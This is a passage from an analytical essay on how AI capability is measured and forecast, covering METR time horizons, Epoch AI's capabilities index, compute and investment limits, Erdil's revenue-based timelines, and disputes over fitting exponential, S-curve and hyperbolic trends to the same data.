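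In his most vivid argument, Lewis takes hours literally as units of capability. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 719 minutes. On this reading, the 426 minutes added by the update were a greater advance than all previous work on AI. Measurement error could explain part of that jump, but Lewis gets the same result for the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, where the errors are smaller. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would likewise be about thirty times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The proportions are very different on ECI. In Epoch AI's data, Opus 4.6 is 5 points above Opus 4.5, which is about 24 points above the original GPT-4.

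Dividing every time horizon by the same number to account for messier real-world work wouldn't help, because the ratios between the horizons would stay the same. Lewis allows that intuition might be wrong, since people perceive brightness and loudness roughly on a logarithmic scale and may perceive ability that way too. But anyone who accepts the exponential should apply it to people as well. A child who goes from times tables to a mathematics doctorate would then have improved by many orders of magnitude, and a model could be a hundred times better than the average expert and still be far below the best. As an example, he asks what time horizon an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity.

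Lewis doesn't think ECI solves the problem. He compares it to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 because the test makers define it that way. Choosing another link function would probably change only details, since even the models' rank order has a 0.97 correlation with their ECI. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, only shifted or stretched. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. Developers also design new benchmarks around what current models can almost do, which he thinks may help explain the apparent acceleration of 2024.

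If someone assembled benchmarks with identical slopes, each equal step on the scale would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor, so the scale would have true intervals. But it would only measure how well models answer test questions. A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test has 2.25 times the odds of a right answer as a student who gets 4, but it would be strange to call the first student 2.25 times as good at math.

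The comparison of Opus versions is a strong reason to reject hours as a unit of capability in the everyday sense, but a much weaker reason to use the logarithm of hours instead. Lewis doesn't claim that the logarithm is the right unit, and he leaves open whether "AI capability" refers to a single quantity.

### Replies from METR and Epoch

Some critics suspected that METR's exponential trend was a product of fitting logistic curves. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied by fitting straight lines to success rates against the logarithm of task length. Many of the fits were poor, but the horizon still grew exponentially. The employee attributed the trend to three facts: METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly across the logarithm of length, models' raw scores have improved at a roughly constant rate, and models consistently find longer tasks harder. Another commenter estimated each model's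 horizon using only its results on tasks of similar length and got much the same trend, with wider margins of error.

Those replies deal with the logistic curve, but two of the three facts are about models and could have turned out otherwise. If scores had stalled for a year, the horizon would have stalled too. Lewis accepts that the relation between scores and human time is an empirical finding, but he disputes what can be inferred from it about capability.

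One of the people who built the task suite answered an earlier form of the objection. They pointed out that on some other benchmarks, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models, so rising scores don't automatically produce an exponential horizon. METR describes a similar case with SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should be a decent stand-in for how long the job would take an engineer.

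The same person also gave a reason to expect the time a task takes to grow exponentially with its complexity. A task at one level usually consists of several from the level below, so each level multiplies the time. Getting groceries, for example, consists of driving to the store, shopping and driving back. The argument is meant to defend the horizon, but it also fits Lewis's reading, because a model that climbed one level a year would make steady progress in complexity while its horizon grew exponentially.

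As for usefulness, the builder would not be surprised if doubling the horizon made work on very long tasks only about 1.2 times as fast. The user has to step in half as often, but each intervention takes longer because the model has written more code and fails in more complicated ways. If every doubling had that effect, a 74-fold increase in the horizon, from 27 hours to a working year, would make such work about three times as fast.

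Epoch AI defends a linear reading of its capabilities index (ECI), stating that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI, and that the slope of the trend has no absolute meaning, though a change in the slope shows faster or slower progress.

The best evidence for this view is that the frontier rose in a roughly straight line even though Ho and colleagues estimated capability without using release dates or training compute. The straightness therefore wasn't built into the scale. Their single capability score for each model, the ECI, also explains on average 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But 2^(ECI/5) would predict those results equally well, and it would rise exponentially. The evidence therefore supports a steady rise in the logarithm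 of models' odds of success on tests, but it can't show that each step is equally impressive.

Small changes in how a measure is defined can also change the shape of its trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a horizon that, like METR's, is measured in hours, but is based on human-level reliability instead of a fixed 50% success rate. This horizon has risen much more steeply than METR's, and the post finds better support for superexponential growth on this measure.

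### Money and concrete events

Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option. What customers pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Money has a true zero, and a doubling of unemployment matters in a way that a doubling of an index may not.

Different economic series have different shapes. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is still hard to see. METR's studies of software developers gave estimates ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain as time horizons rose from about one hour to five. Prices also depend on competition and subsidies, and comparing them over time means deciding how to adjust for inflation and product changes.

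For narrower questions, he would drop the general unit of capability. Someone asking whether AI has become a serious cybersecurity risk can look at attacks, insurance premiums and the number of newly discovered software flaws. These are imperfect guides, but people can check forecasts about them without agreeing on how to define capability.

Lewis doesn't rule out that AI capability could eventually have a proper scale. Early thermometers also gave different readings, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, and scientists had to refine theory and measurement together for a long time to produce a scale that didn't depend on the liquid. But those readings differed only a little, and thermometer makers could check them against the freezing and boiling points of water. AI measures produce curves with different shapes, and there are very few such fixed points to check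 them against.

### What a choice of units does to a date

Changing units doesn't change the date of a real event. The first model with a horizon of one working year will arrive on the same day whether we describe the milestone as 2,000 hours, eleven doublings from one hour, or some number of ECI points. If a forecaster draws a curve in hours and converts every point to another unit, the curve changes shape but reaches the milestone on the same date.

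Forecast dates depend on the unit in which the forecaster assumes the trend will be straight. Every row of the next table takes the same two measurements, one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, and extends them in a straight line in the unit shown.

| Unit in which growth stays straight | Time to a working month (167 hours) | Time to a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 9 years | 126 years |
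| Square root of hours | 3 years | 16 years |
| Logarithm of hours | 11 months | 26 months |
| −1/(hours^0.1) | 9 months | 18 months |

In the last row, growth is superexponential, and the horizon becomes infinite after a little more than four years. Two measurements aren't enough to favor any of these units over the others. A longer record can narrow the choice. In March 2025, for example, METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data much better than a straight line in hours. But straight lines in different units can fit past data almost equally well and still give different forecasts.

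Professional forecasts are just as sensitive. METR points to a setting in the AI Futures Project's model that controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the first AI system that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050. There is a good argument that the horizon will eventually grow superexponentially, since an AI system that can do any task a person can do would have no finite horizon. But there is little data on how soon or how sharply that will happen.

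Hanson's fraction of the distance to human-level AI is one more unit, and nobody knows how to convert it into hours or ECI points. Calculating a date from it requires the same assumption as with the other units, that progress will keep adding equal amounts in that unit. Evidence for such an assumption would have to come from how better models are produced, above all from how much models improve when developers spend more on computing power, data and research.

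## Why exponentially growing inputs can buy only steady gains

Since 2020, developers have multiplied the computing power behind their largest training runs about fivefold every year. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have improved by a fairly constant 14 points a year since late 2024. The usual explanation is that each multiplication of resources buys the same additional amount of capability. If C stands for capability and R for resources such as computing power, then

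C = a + b · log R

Here a and b are constants, and a larger b means better returns. If resources grow exponentially from a starting level R0 at rate g, they reach R = R0 · e^(gt) after t years. The natural logarithm of R is then log R0 + gt, so

C = (a + b · log R0) + b · g · t

The part in brackets doesn't change, so capability rises in a straight line with a slope of b · g.

If g halves, capability still rises in a straight line, but half as fast. Because g is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, halving it means resources grow about 2.2× a year instead of 5×. If resources grow by only a fixed amount each year, the yearly gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. Progress stops only if resources stop growing.

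### Measured returns to computing power

The best-measured case of diminishing returns is pretraining loss. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate this loss to a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The computation required is roughly 6 × N × D. Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and developers split each tenfold increase in computation equally between a larger model and more text. The reducible part of the loss then falls by 29% with each tenfold increase, from 1 to 0.71, 0.50 and 0.35.

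Raw loss therefore improves by less and less, and only the logarithm of its reducible part falls in a straight line. The formula for C is a looser claim about what models can do. It fits many benchmarks, where scores rise by roughly equal amounts each time computing power grows by the same factor, until the test becomes too easy. But capability can rise without much change in loss. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly in 2026. He attributes the progress between those two models almost entirely to later stages of training and to reasoning models.

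Each step in a steady trend can still be large. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* makes a rough guess that ten times as much effective compute raises a model by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute.

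The post also puts the normal pace of AI progress at about 15× effective compute a year, which would improve a model's performance by 1.4 standard deviations. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. A model that started at the median would reach that level in three and a half years, improving by the same amount each year. The error bars are huge, as the post acknowledges, and exam results may exaggerate how well a model would do the job.

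### What happens when resource growth slows

One online commenter calls AI progress linear for this reason, and expects it to slow down without reaching a plateau. Investment in AI can't keep growing at its recent pace. Once it levels off, chips will still deliver more computation per dollar each year, as they have for decades, so resources will keep growing exponentially, but at a lower rate. The commenter expects progress to be about three times slower after 2029 to 2032, so an improvement that previously took two and a half years would take about eight. A fundamentally new algorithm or AI reaching some critical level of capability could upset this forecast.

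Under the formula, progress slows threefold if compute growth drops from 3.5× a year to 1.5×. On Epoch AI's index, progress would fall from 14 points a year to just under 5, which corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon each year. Even if the slowdown began today, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working year in less than seven years, provided the conversion between the index and the time horizon holds over that range.

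The gap between today's AI and advanced AI may be much larger. Nobody knows the real figure, but suppose advanced AI requires 100,000 times the effective compute of today's best models. If algorithms didn't improve, compute growth of 4.5× a year would close the gap in about 8 years, and growth of 1.4× a year would close it in about 34.

But algorithms do improve. Ho and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year, and this factor multiplies the growth in actual compute.

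| Algorithmic progress | Years to close the gap, compute growing 4.5× a year | Years to close the gap, compute growing 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 34 |
| Compute needs halve every 14 months | 5.5 | 12 |
| Compute needs halve every 8 months | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| Compute needs halve every 5 months | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Halving every 8 months at first, slowing in proportion to compute growth | 4.5 | 20 |

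If algorithmic progress continues steadily at the central estimate, the compute slowdown causes a delay of only four years, but the delay is almost sixteen years if algorithmic progress slows along with compute. That could happen because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms and to check that they work at large scale. Anyone who expects a compute slowdown to leave decades to prepare therefore has to argue that it would also slow algorithmic progress.

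### Limits in money, chips and power

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute grows 5× a year. Training costs grow 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49×, which multiply to about the same figure. On a log scale, three quarters of the growth comes from spending. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at this rate, the slope b · g would fall to a quarter of its current value.

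There are already signs that training compute can't keep growing 5× a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Training runs can outgrow chip sales for a while if companies devote a larger share of their chips to them or train for longer, but both have limits. In mid-2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world had about 20 million AI chips and was on pace for 200 million by the end of 2028, which is still growth of more than 2.5× a year.

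Money may become the tightest limit. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, a five-gigawatt data center campus would cost about $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power supply. At the same prices, a campus ten times larger would cost $2 trillion. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would together invest about $600 billion in 2026.

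In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expects ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, to be the main constraint by 2030. He also foresees a severe shortage of memory chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains why chips were easier to get at first. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI designs. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) estimated that AI chips used about 15% of chipmaking capacity. From that level, AI chip output could double fewer than three times before using all existing capacity, and further growth would require new factories.

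Patel doesn't expect electricity to hold back the United States, but AI's demand for it is growing fast. According to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026), which summarizes Stanford University's AI Index, AI data centers worldwide drew about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* finds that the power needed to train a frontier model doubles every year. At that rate, a one-gigawatt training run would grow to 32 gigawatts in five years, more than all those data centers drew combined.

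Construction time could slow growth before any of these limits stops it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data center takes one to three years to build and a new advanced chip factory takes four to five. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Investors who want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next must therefore wait longer each time. On the 2025 trend, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but longer lead times would postpone that to about 2035.

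Investors may not wait, however, and builders can work much faster than usual. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Epoch AI now expects the main trends to continue through 2030. In a post, Redwood Research guessed that compute growth would slow around 2029, and that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after that. These estimates suggest a slowdown in the early 2030s, which will be too late to make much difference if advanced AI requires only a few more years of progress at today's pace.

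### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what such a slowdown would do to METR's measure. In their model, a time horizon depends on effective compute, and researchers discover better algorithms at a rate that depends on the computing power available for experiments. Once algorithmic progress has adjusted to the growth of experimental compute,

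growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + k × growth of experimental compute)

Growth here means growth of the logarithm. The constant γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and k measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experiments. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the horizon's growth.

They tested one part of this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that share training methods, so compute varies while algorithms stay nearly fixed. On a log-log chart, horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. The estimated γ was 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon almost three times as long. The line flattened somewhat for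 the largest models.

The three researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and compared it with a simple continuation of the trend. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrived in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay was seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. When the researchers allowed returns to decline as compute grows, as the flattening suggests, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

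The result depends heavily on the assumption about algorithms. The main model leaves out researchers' labor, human or artificial, so AI can't speed up progress by doing research itself. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the result, since halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI systems could replace much of the experimental compute as well as the researchers, the model would no longer apply.

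The other main objection comes from recent history. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, argues that in 2024 and 2025 AI companies gained about two years of extra progress without increasing compute any faster. They used new methods, above all large-scale reinforcement learning, in which an AI system practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Capability may therefore depend less on compute than the model assumes. The post nevertheless forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of one so far.

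In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected compute limits to slow the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms to offset part of the slowdown.

The faster pace has also left less progress for a slowdown to delay. Whitfill and his colleagues started from a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months. At the current pace, a one-month horizon would arrive in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown could still delay longer horizons. If spending on compute froze now and chips kept improving at 1.49× a year, the formula would give one doubling every two years (with k = 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues quote). A horizon of one working year would then be about 12 years away.

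### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, expected even a broad expansion of AI to take decades. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, a milestone close to advanced AI, and a 30% chance of reaching it within ten years.

He preferred to extrapolate revenue because no benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, which produces a quarter of the world's output. He multiplied this by four to get about $30 trillion, then reduced it to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. He assumed that full automation would arrive when Nvidia's revenue reached that level. He thought the most plausible path was between exponential and linear growth, with the growth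 rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% under linear growth.

The internet industry was his main precedent. Its worldwide revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dot-com boom, growth slowed about tenfold, and inflation-adjusted revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000.

Erdil also argued from computing power. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^25 operations a second, around 2,500 times as many as all Nvidia's data center chips could perform at the end of 2024. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at about 1,000 times in translation and less than 10 times in tasks such as online research. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that people do well, until AI needs at least as much computation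 as the workers it replaces. If current trends in chip prices continue for 20 years, $10 trillion a year would then buy ten times the computing power of all human brains.

We can check the revenue paths against two more years of data. In this table, all three start from the $35.1 billion that Nvidia earned in the quarter to October 2024. The linear path adds $20 billion in annualized revenue every quarter, which is Erdil's figure. The exponential path grows by 1.9× a year, roughly what his exponential forecast of seven to eight years requires. The intermediate path starts at the same rate. The last column restarts the paths in October 2026, using the latest year's growth.

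| Path | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 | Years from October 2026 to $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $55 billion | $75 billion | 83 |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling | $61 billion | $94 billion | 16 |
| Exponential | $67 billion | $127 billion | 5 |
| Actual | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion | |

In the first year, linear growth gave the best forecast. Nvidia (2025) reported a 62% annual increase in revenue, well below the exponential path. Growth then sped up, to 106% in the quarter to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026) and 103% in the quarter to October (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Revenue ended the second year closer to the exponential path than to the intermediate one. Nvidia also had $390 billion in commitments to suppliers, more than half of it due in its next financial year, so it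 evidently doesn't expect demand to collapse soon.

These figures count against the slowdown Erdil expected, but two years of data can't settle what will happen over twenty years. Internet revenue also kept doubling for a decade before it slowed. Even after the fast year, his intermediate rule puts the automation of remote work in the early 2040s.

The $20 trillion threshold is easier to dispute. It assumes that Nvidia would earn about as much as remote workers do now. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the cost, or if most of the revenue went to other companies, the threshold might be only $2 trillion a year. At the latest year's pace, Nvidia would reach that level in two years on the exponential path, three on the intermediate path and less than seven on the linear one. Erdil answers that AI won't be so cheap at first. In 2025, an AI chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100 brought in only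 about $10,000 a year, close to the world's average output per person. Revenue per chip hadn't grown since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had improved greatly.

Erdil's comparison with human brains also depends on how fast companies add chips. If installed computing power kept growing at 3.3× a year, the rate the AI Index reports since 2022, it would match all human brains in 2031. His date is much later because he doubts that spending can grow that fast before AI has automated much of the economy. The most common reply is that AI could speed up its own development by automating AI research first. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance to a tenfold acceleration of this kind within a decade.

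### Productivity has grown in equal steps

Economists have found a similar pattern in productivity. Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the quantities of labor and capital don't explain, and it roughly reflects better technology and organization. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that it grows linearly, not exponentially as textbook models assume. With US productivity in 1947 set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.45% growth at first, but only half that after forty years, because productivity had doubled.

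Philippon fitted both models to data from 1947 to 1983 and projected them to 2019. The linear forecast was much more accurate. Across 23 countries and 129 years, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60% larger. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) repeated the comparison in *Is Growth Additive?* with a method that updates each model's probability as new data arrive. For the United States, the linear model's probability approached 100% by 2022, even when they started with a strong presumption against it.

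Research effort grew substantially over the same period. The economy as a whole therefore seems to behave like the formula for C, with growing inputs producing steady gains. Philippon concluded that a better technology makes the economy more efficient without making later discoveries exponentially easier. This supports expecting linear AI progress, but productivity is an average over thousands of technologies and may be a poor guide to any one of them.

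The precedent is less reassuring about effects, because even when productivity grows linearly, output per worker rises by increasing amounts as better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. The yearly gain in productivity can also change. Philippon found breaks in the trend in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930, and linked the later two to the Industrial Revolution and to electricity. In the 2026 estimates, the yearly gain in the United States rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, with productivity in 1890 set to 1. Neither the linear nor the exponential model predicted this change, and both gave forecasts for the 1950s that were much too low.

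## Whether the data can tell the curves apart

Philippon could compare two growth curves because economists have more than a century of productivity figures. The comparable record for AI covers about seven years and a few dozen models. Forecasters have fitted straight lines, exponentials, S-curves and hyperbolas to it, and their conclusions for 2026 range from a plateau to an infinite time horizon. Most of them used the same dataset, from METR.

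### METR's seven-month doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon. The paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The 66 shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take from one minute to about 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems that take a full working day. The team estimated how long the tasks take from more than 800 attempts by skilled people, who worked 2,529 hours in total. Thirteen AI models released since 2019 then tried the tasks, usually about eight times per task.

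The team calculated a 50% horizon for each model and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The line explained at least 96% of the variation. Its slope implied that the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. The team trusted the slope more than any single horizon, because unusually hard tasks lower every model's horizon, which shifts the line down without changing its slope much.

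The estimated doubling time depended heavily on the length of the record. In early work for the study, the team had only models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months. With 2024 models alone, it was three months. The team decided that no forecast from so short a period would be robust, so they wrote the very short tasks, which even GPT-2 can sometimes do, to extend the record back to 2019.

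Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, and both fitted poorly. The next table shows how poorly the straight line fits, alongside an exponential that doubles every 212 days. Both curves end at the 59 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and the line starts from zero with GPT-2 in February 2019.

| Model | Release | Measured horizon | Straight line | Exponential |
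|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Under 1 minute | 13 minutes | 12 seconds |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 9 minutes | 46 minutes | 12 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 51 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes | 52 minutes | 26 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 57 minutes | 45 minutes |

The exponential is too high for 2024 as well, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was somewhat ahead of the long-run trend. But the line is five times too high for GPT-4 and at least thirteen times too high for GPT-3.

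The team avoided more flexible curves. With only a dozen frontier models, a curve with extra parameters would probably fit the noise. An S-curve also starts out almost exponential, so without some sign of leveling off, they thought it "essentially impossible to predict" whether or when a plateau would come.

### An S-curve that bends in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, thought the sign was already there. They took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted an S-curve:

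h = γ · σ(δ1 · d + δ2)

In this formula, h is the horizon, d is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. The two δs set the curve's steepness and the date of its inflection point. The best fit put the inflection point on June 6, 2025. If that was right, the horizon's growth, measured in hours, had been slowing for eight months when the paper appeared in February 2026. The three researchers interpret the progress since the first reasoning models as the nearly straight middle of the S-curve.

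They then proposed a reason for this shape. In their second model, capability is a product of two parts:

h = γ1 · b(d) · (1 + γ2 · r(d))

The base capability, b, comes from pretraining and other ordinary training. The reasoning capability, r, comes from the extra training that reasoning models get, and it counts as zero for other models. The two parts multiply because reasoning adds more to a strong base model than to a weak one. Each follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points of November 21, 2024 for the base and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base capability grew exponentially until scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total rising.

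Ge and colleagues also proved how the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows. With three curves, each at first grows like e^x, so the product grows like e^(3x). Once the first has leveled off, the product grows roughly like e^(2x), then like e^x, and after the last inflection it flattens. An observer could mistake most of this for a single exponential. The growth continues only while some component is still in its early phase, so a forecaster has to judge whether anyone will find another improvement as large as reasoning. The researchers left that judgment to people who know the field better.

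This is a reasonable account of how a technology can keep growing through a series of breakthroughs that each run out, but it fits the AI record less well. In the simplified version they proved, growth slows each time a component levels off, whereas METR's doubling time shortened once reasoning models arrived. The full model can accommodate this because reasoning has its own speed and starting date. The base component is harder to reconcile with the record, because the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss leveled off and then sped up, which a single S-curve can't do.

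### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured horizons. The square root gives a typical error, which must be in minutes because no other unit makes sense of these figures for horizons of up to a few hours.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error | What the fitting method optimized |
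|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes | Squared error in the horizon |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes | Likelihood of the results on individual tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes | Likelihood of the results on individual tasks |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Likelihood of the results on individual tasks |

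The S-curve's error is one twelfth of the exponential's, but this doesn't show that it fits better, because the two curves were fitted to minimize different errors. Suppose a curve predicts 2 minutes for a model that manages 1 minute, and 200 minutes for a model that manages 100. Both predictions are double the true value, so the errors are equal on a logarithmic scale. In minutes, the second error is 100 times larger, and once squared it counts 10,000 times as much. METR's exponential was fitted to proportional errors for every model since GPT-2. The S-curve was fitted to errors in minutes, so an error of 5 minutes counted the same for GPT-3, where it is enormous, as for GPT-5, where it is small. As a result, the last few models determined nearly all of the S-curve's shape.

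Scoring both curves in minutes therefore favors the S-curve, which Ge and colleagues fitted in minutes. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and both curves were scored only on the data used to fit them. The last row of the table suggests that the scores are weak evidence about shape. The model in that row, a product of base and reasoning exponentials, can imitate a plain exponential if the reasoning part is made negligible. If it had been fitted to minimize error in minutes, it would have done at least as well as METR's curve. Its error is eight times larger, so the fitting method must be the cause.

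Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that the comparison "is not fair" because the methods differ, and that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. They wanted to show that a plateau was plausible. They gave the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in the abstract they still presented the work as a warning about fragile forecasts and said they weren't making a rigorous forecast themselves.

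The same mistake has also made growth look faster than exponential. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a writer on LessWrong fitted a hyperbola to METR's horizons:

H = C / (tS − t)^q

Under the hyperbola, the horizon H goes to infinity as the date t approaches tS. With q = 1, the hyperbola's squared error was a third of the exponential's, and it shrank further with larger q. The horizon would become infinite in autumn 2025 with q = 1, in May 2026 with q = 2 and in November 2026 with q = 3.

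Another user read the code and found that the writer had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons. When the critic fitted both curves to the horizons, the exponential's total error fell from 1.29 to 0.11, about half that of the hyperbola with q = 2. When the critic fitted both to logarithms, the exponential fitted better by a much wider margin. The writer agreed and put a correction at the top of the post. The critic also warned that an S-curve fitted the same data slightly better than the exponential, and a double exponential (an exponential of an exponential) fitted almost equally well, yet the two give opposite forecasts.

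### Four curves through the same points

A fairer comparison fits every curve by the same method. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis on LessWrong, does this with a formula close to METR's own. The main difference is that its formula allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, whereas METR's treats them as equally hard.

The reanalysis tried four paths for ability over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can bend either way; and a saturating path, which levels off. The writer scored each path by estimating how well it predicts a result left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which the writer treated as no real difference, and by at most about 3 when the writer added METR's older data. The success probabilities predicted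 by the four paths were also almost equally accurate.

The forecasts differ much more:

| Path of ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
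| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

On the straight path, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). At that rate, it would reach a working month of 167 hours before the post's one-month dates, so the post evidently counts a month as roughly 720 clock hours.

The scores are a weak test of a forecast. Each left-out result belongs to a model whose other results are still in the data, so a good score shows that a curve can fill gaps in the record, not that it can predict next year's models. The writer also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the writer's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

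The power law allowed for growth slower than exponential, but fitting it to the data ruled out that kind of slowdown, though only within that model. A sudden plateau remained possible because the saturating path fitted the data about as well as the others.

The post also estimated that METR's horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long. People who work with METR disputed this in the comments. One, a statistician, had built a similar Bayesian model whose 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose length METR had guessed, and said that human completion times existed for only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. The dispute affects the level of the curve more than its shape. On the straight path, using the shorter 80% horizons delays the one-month date by 20 months but does not change the doubling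 time.

### How far the points can move

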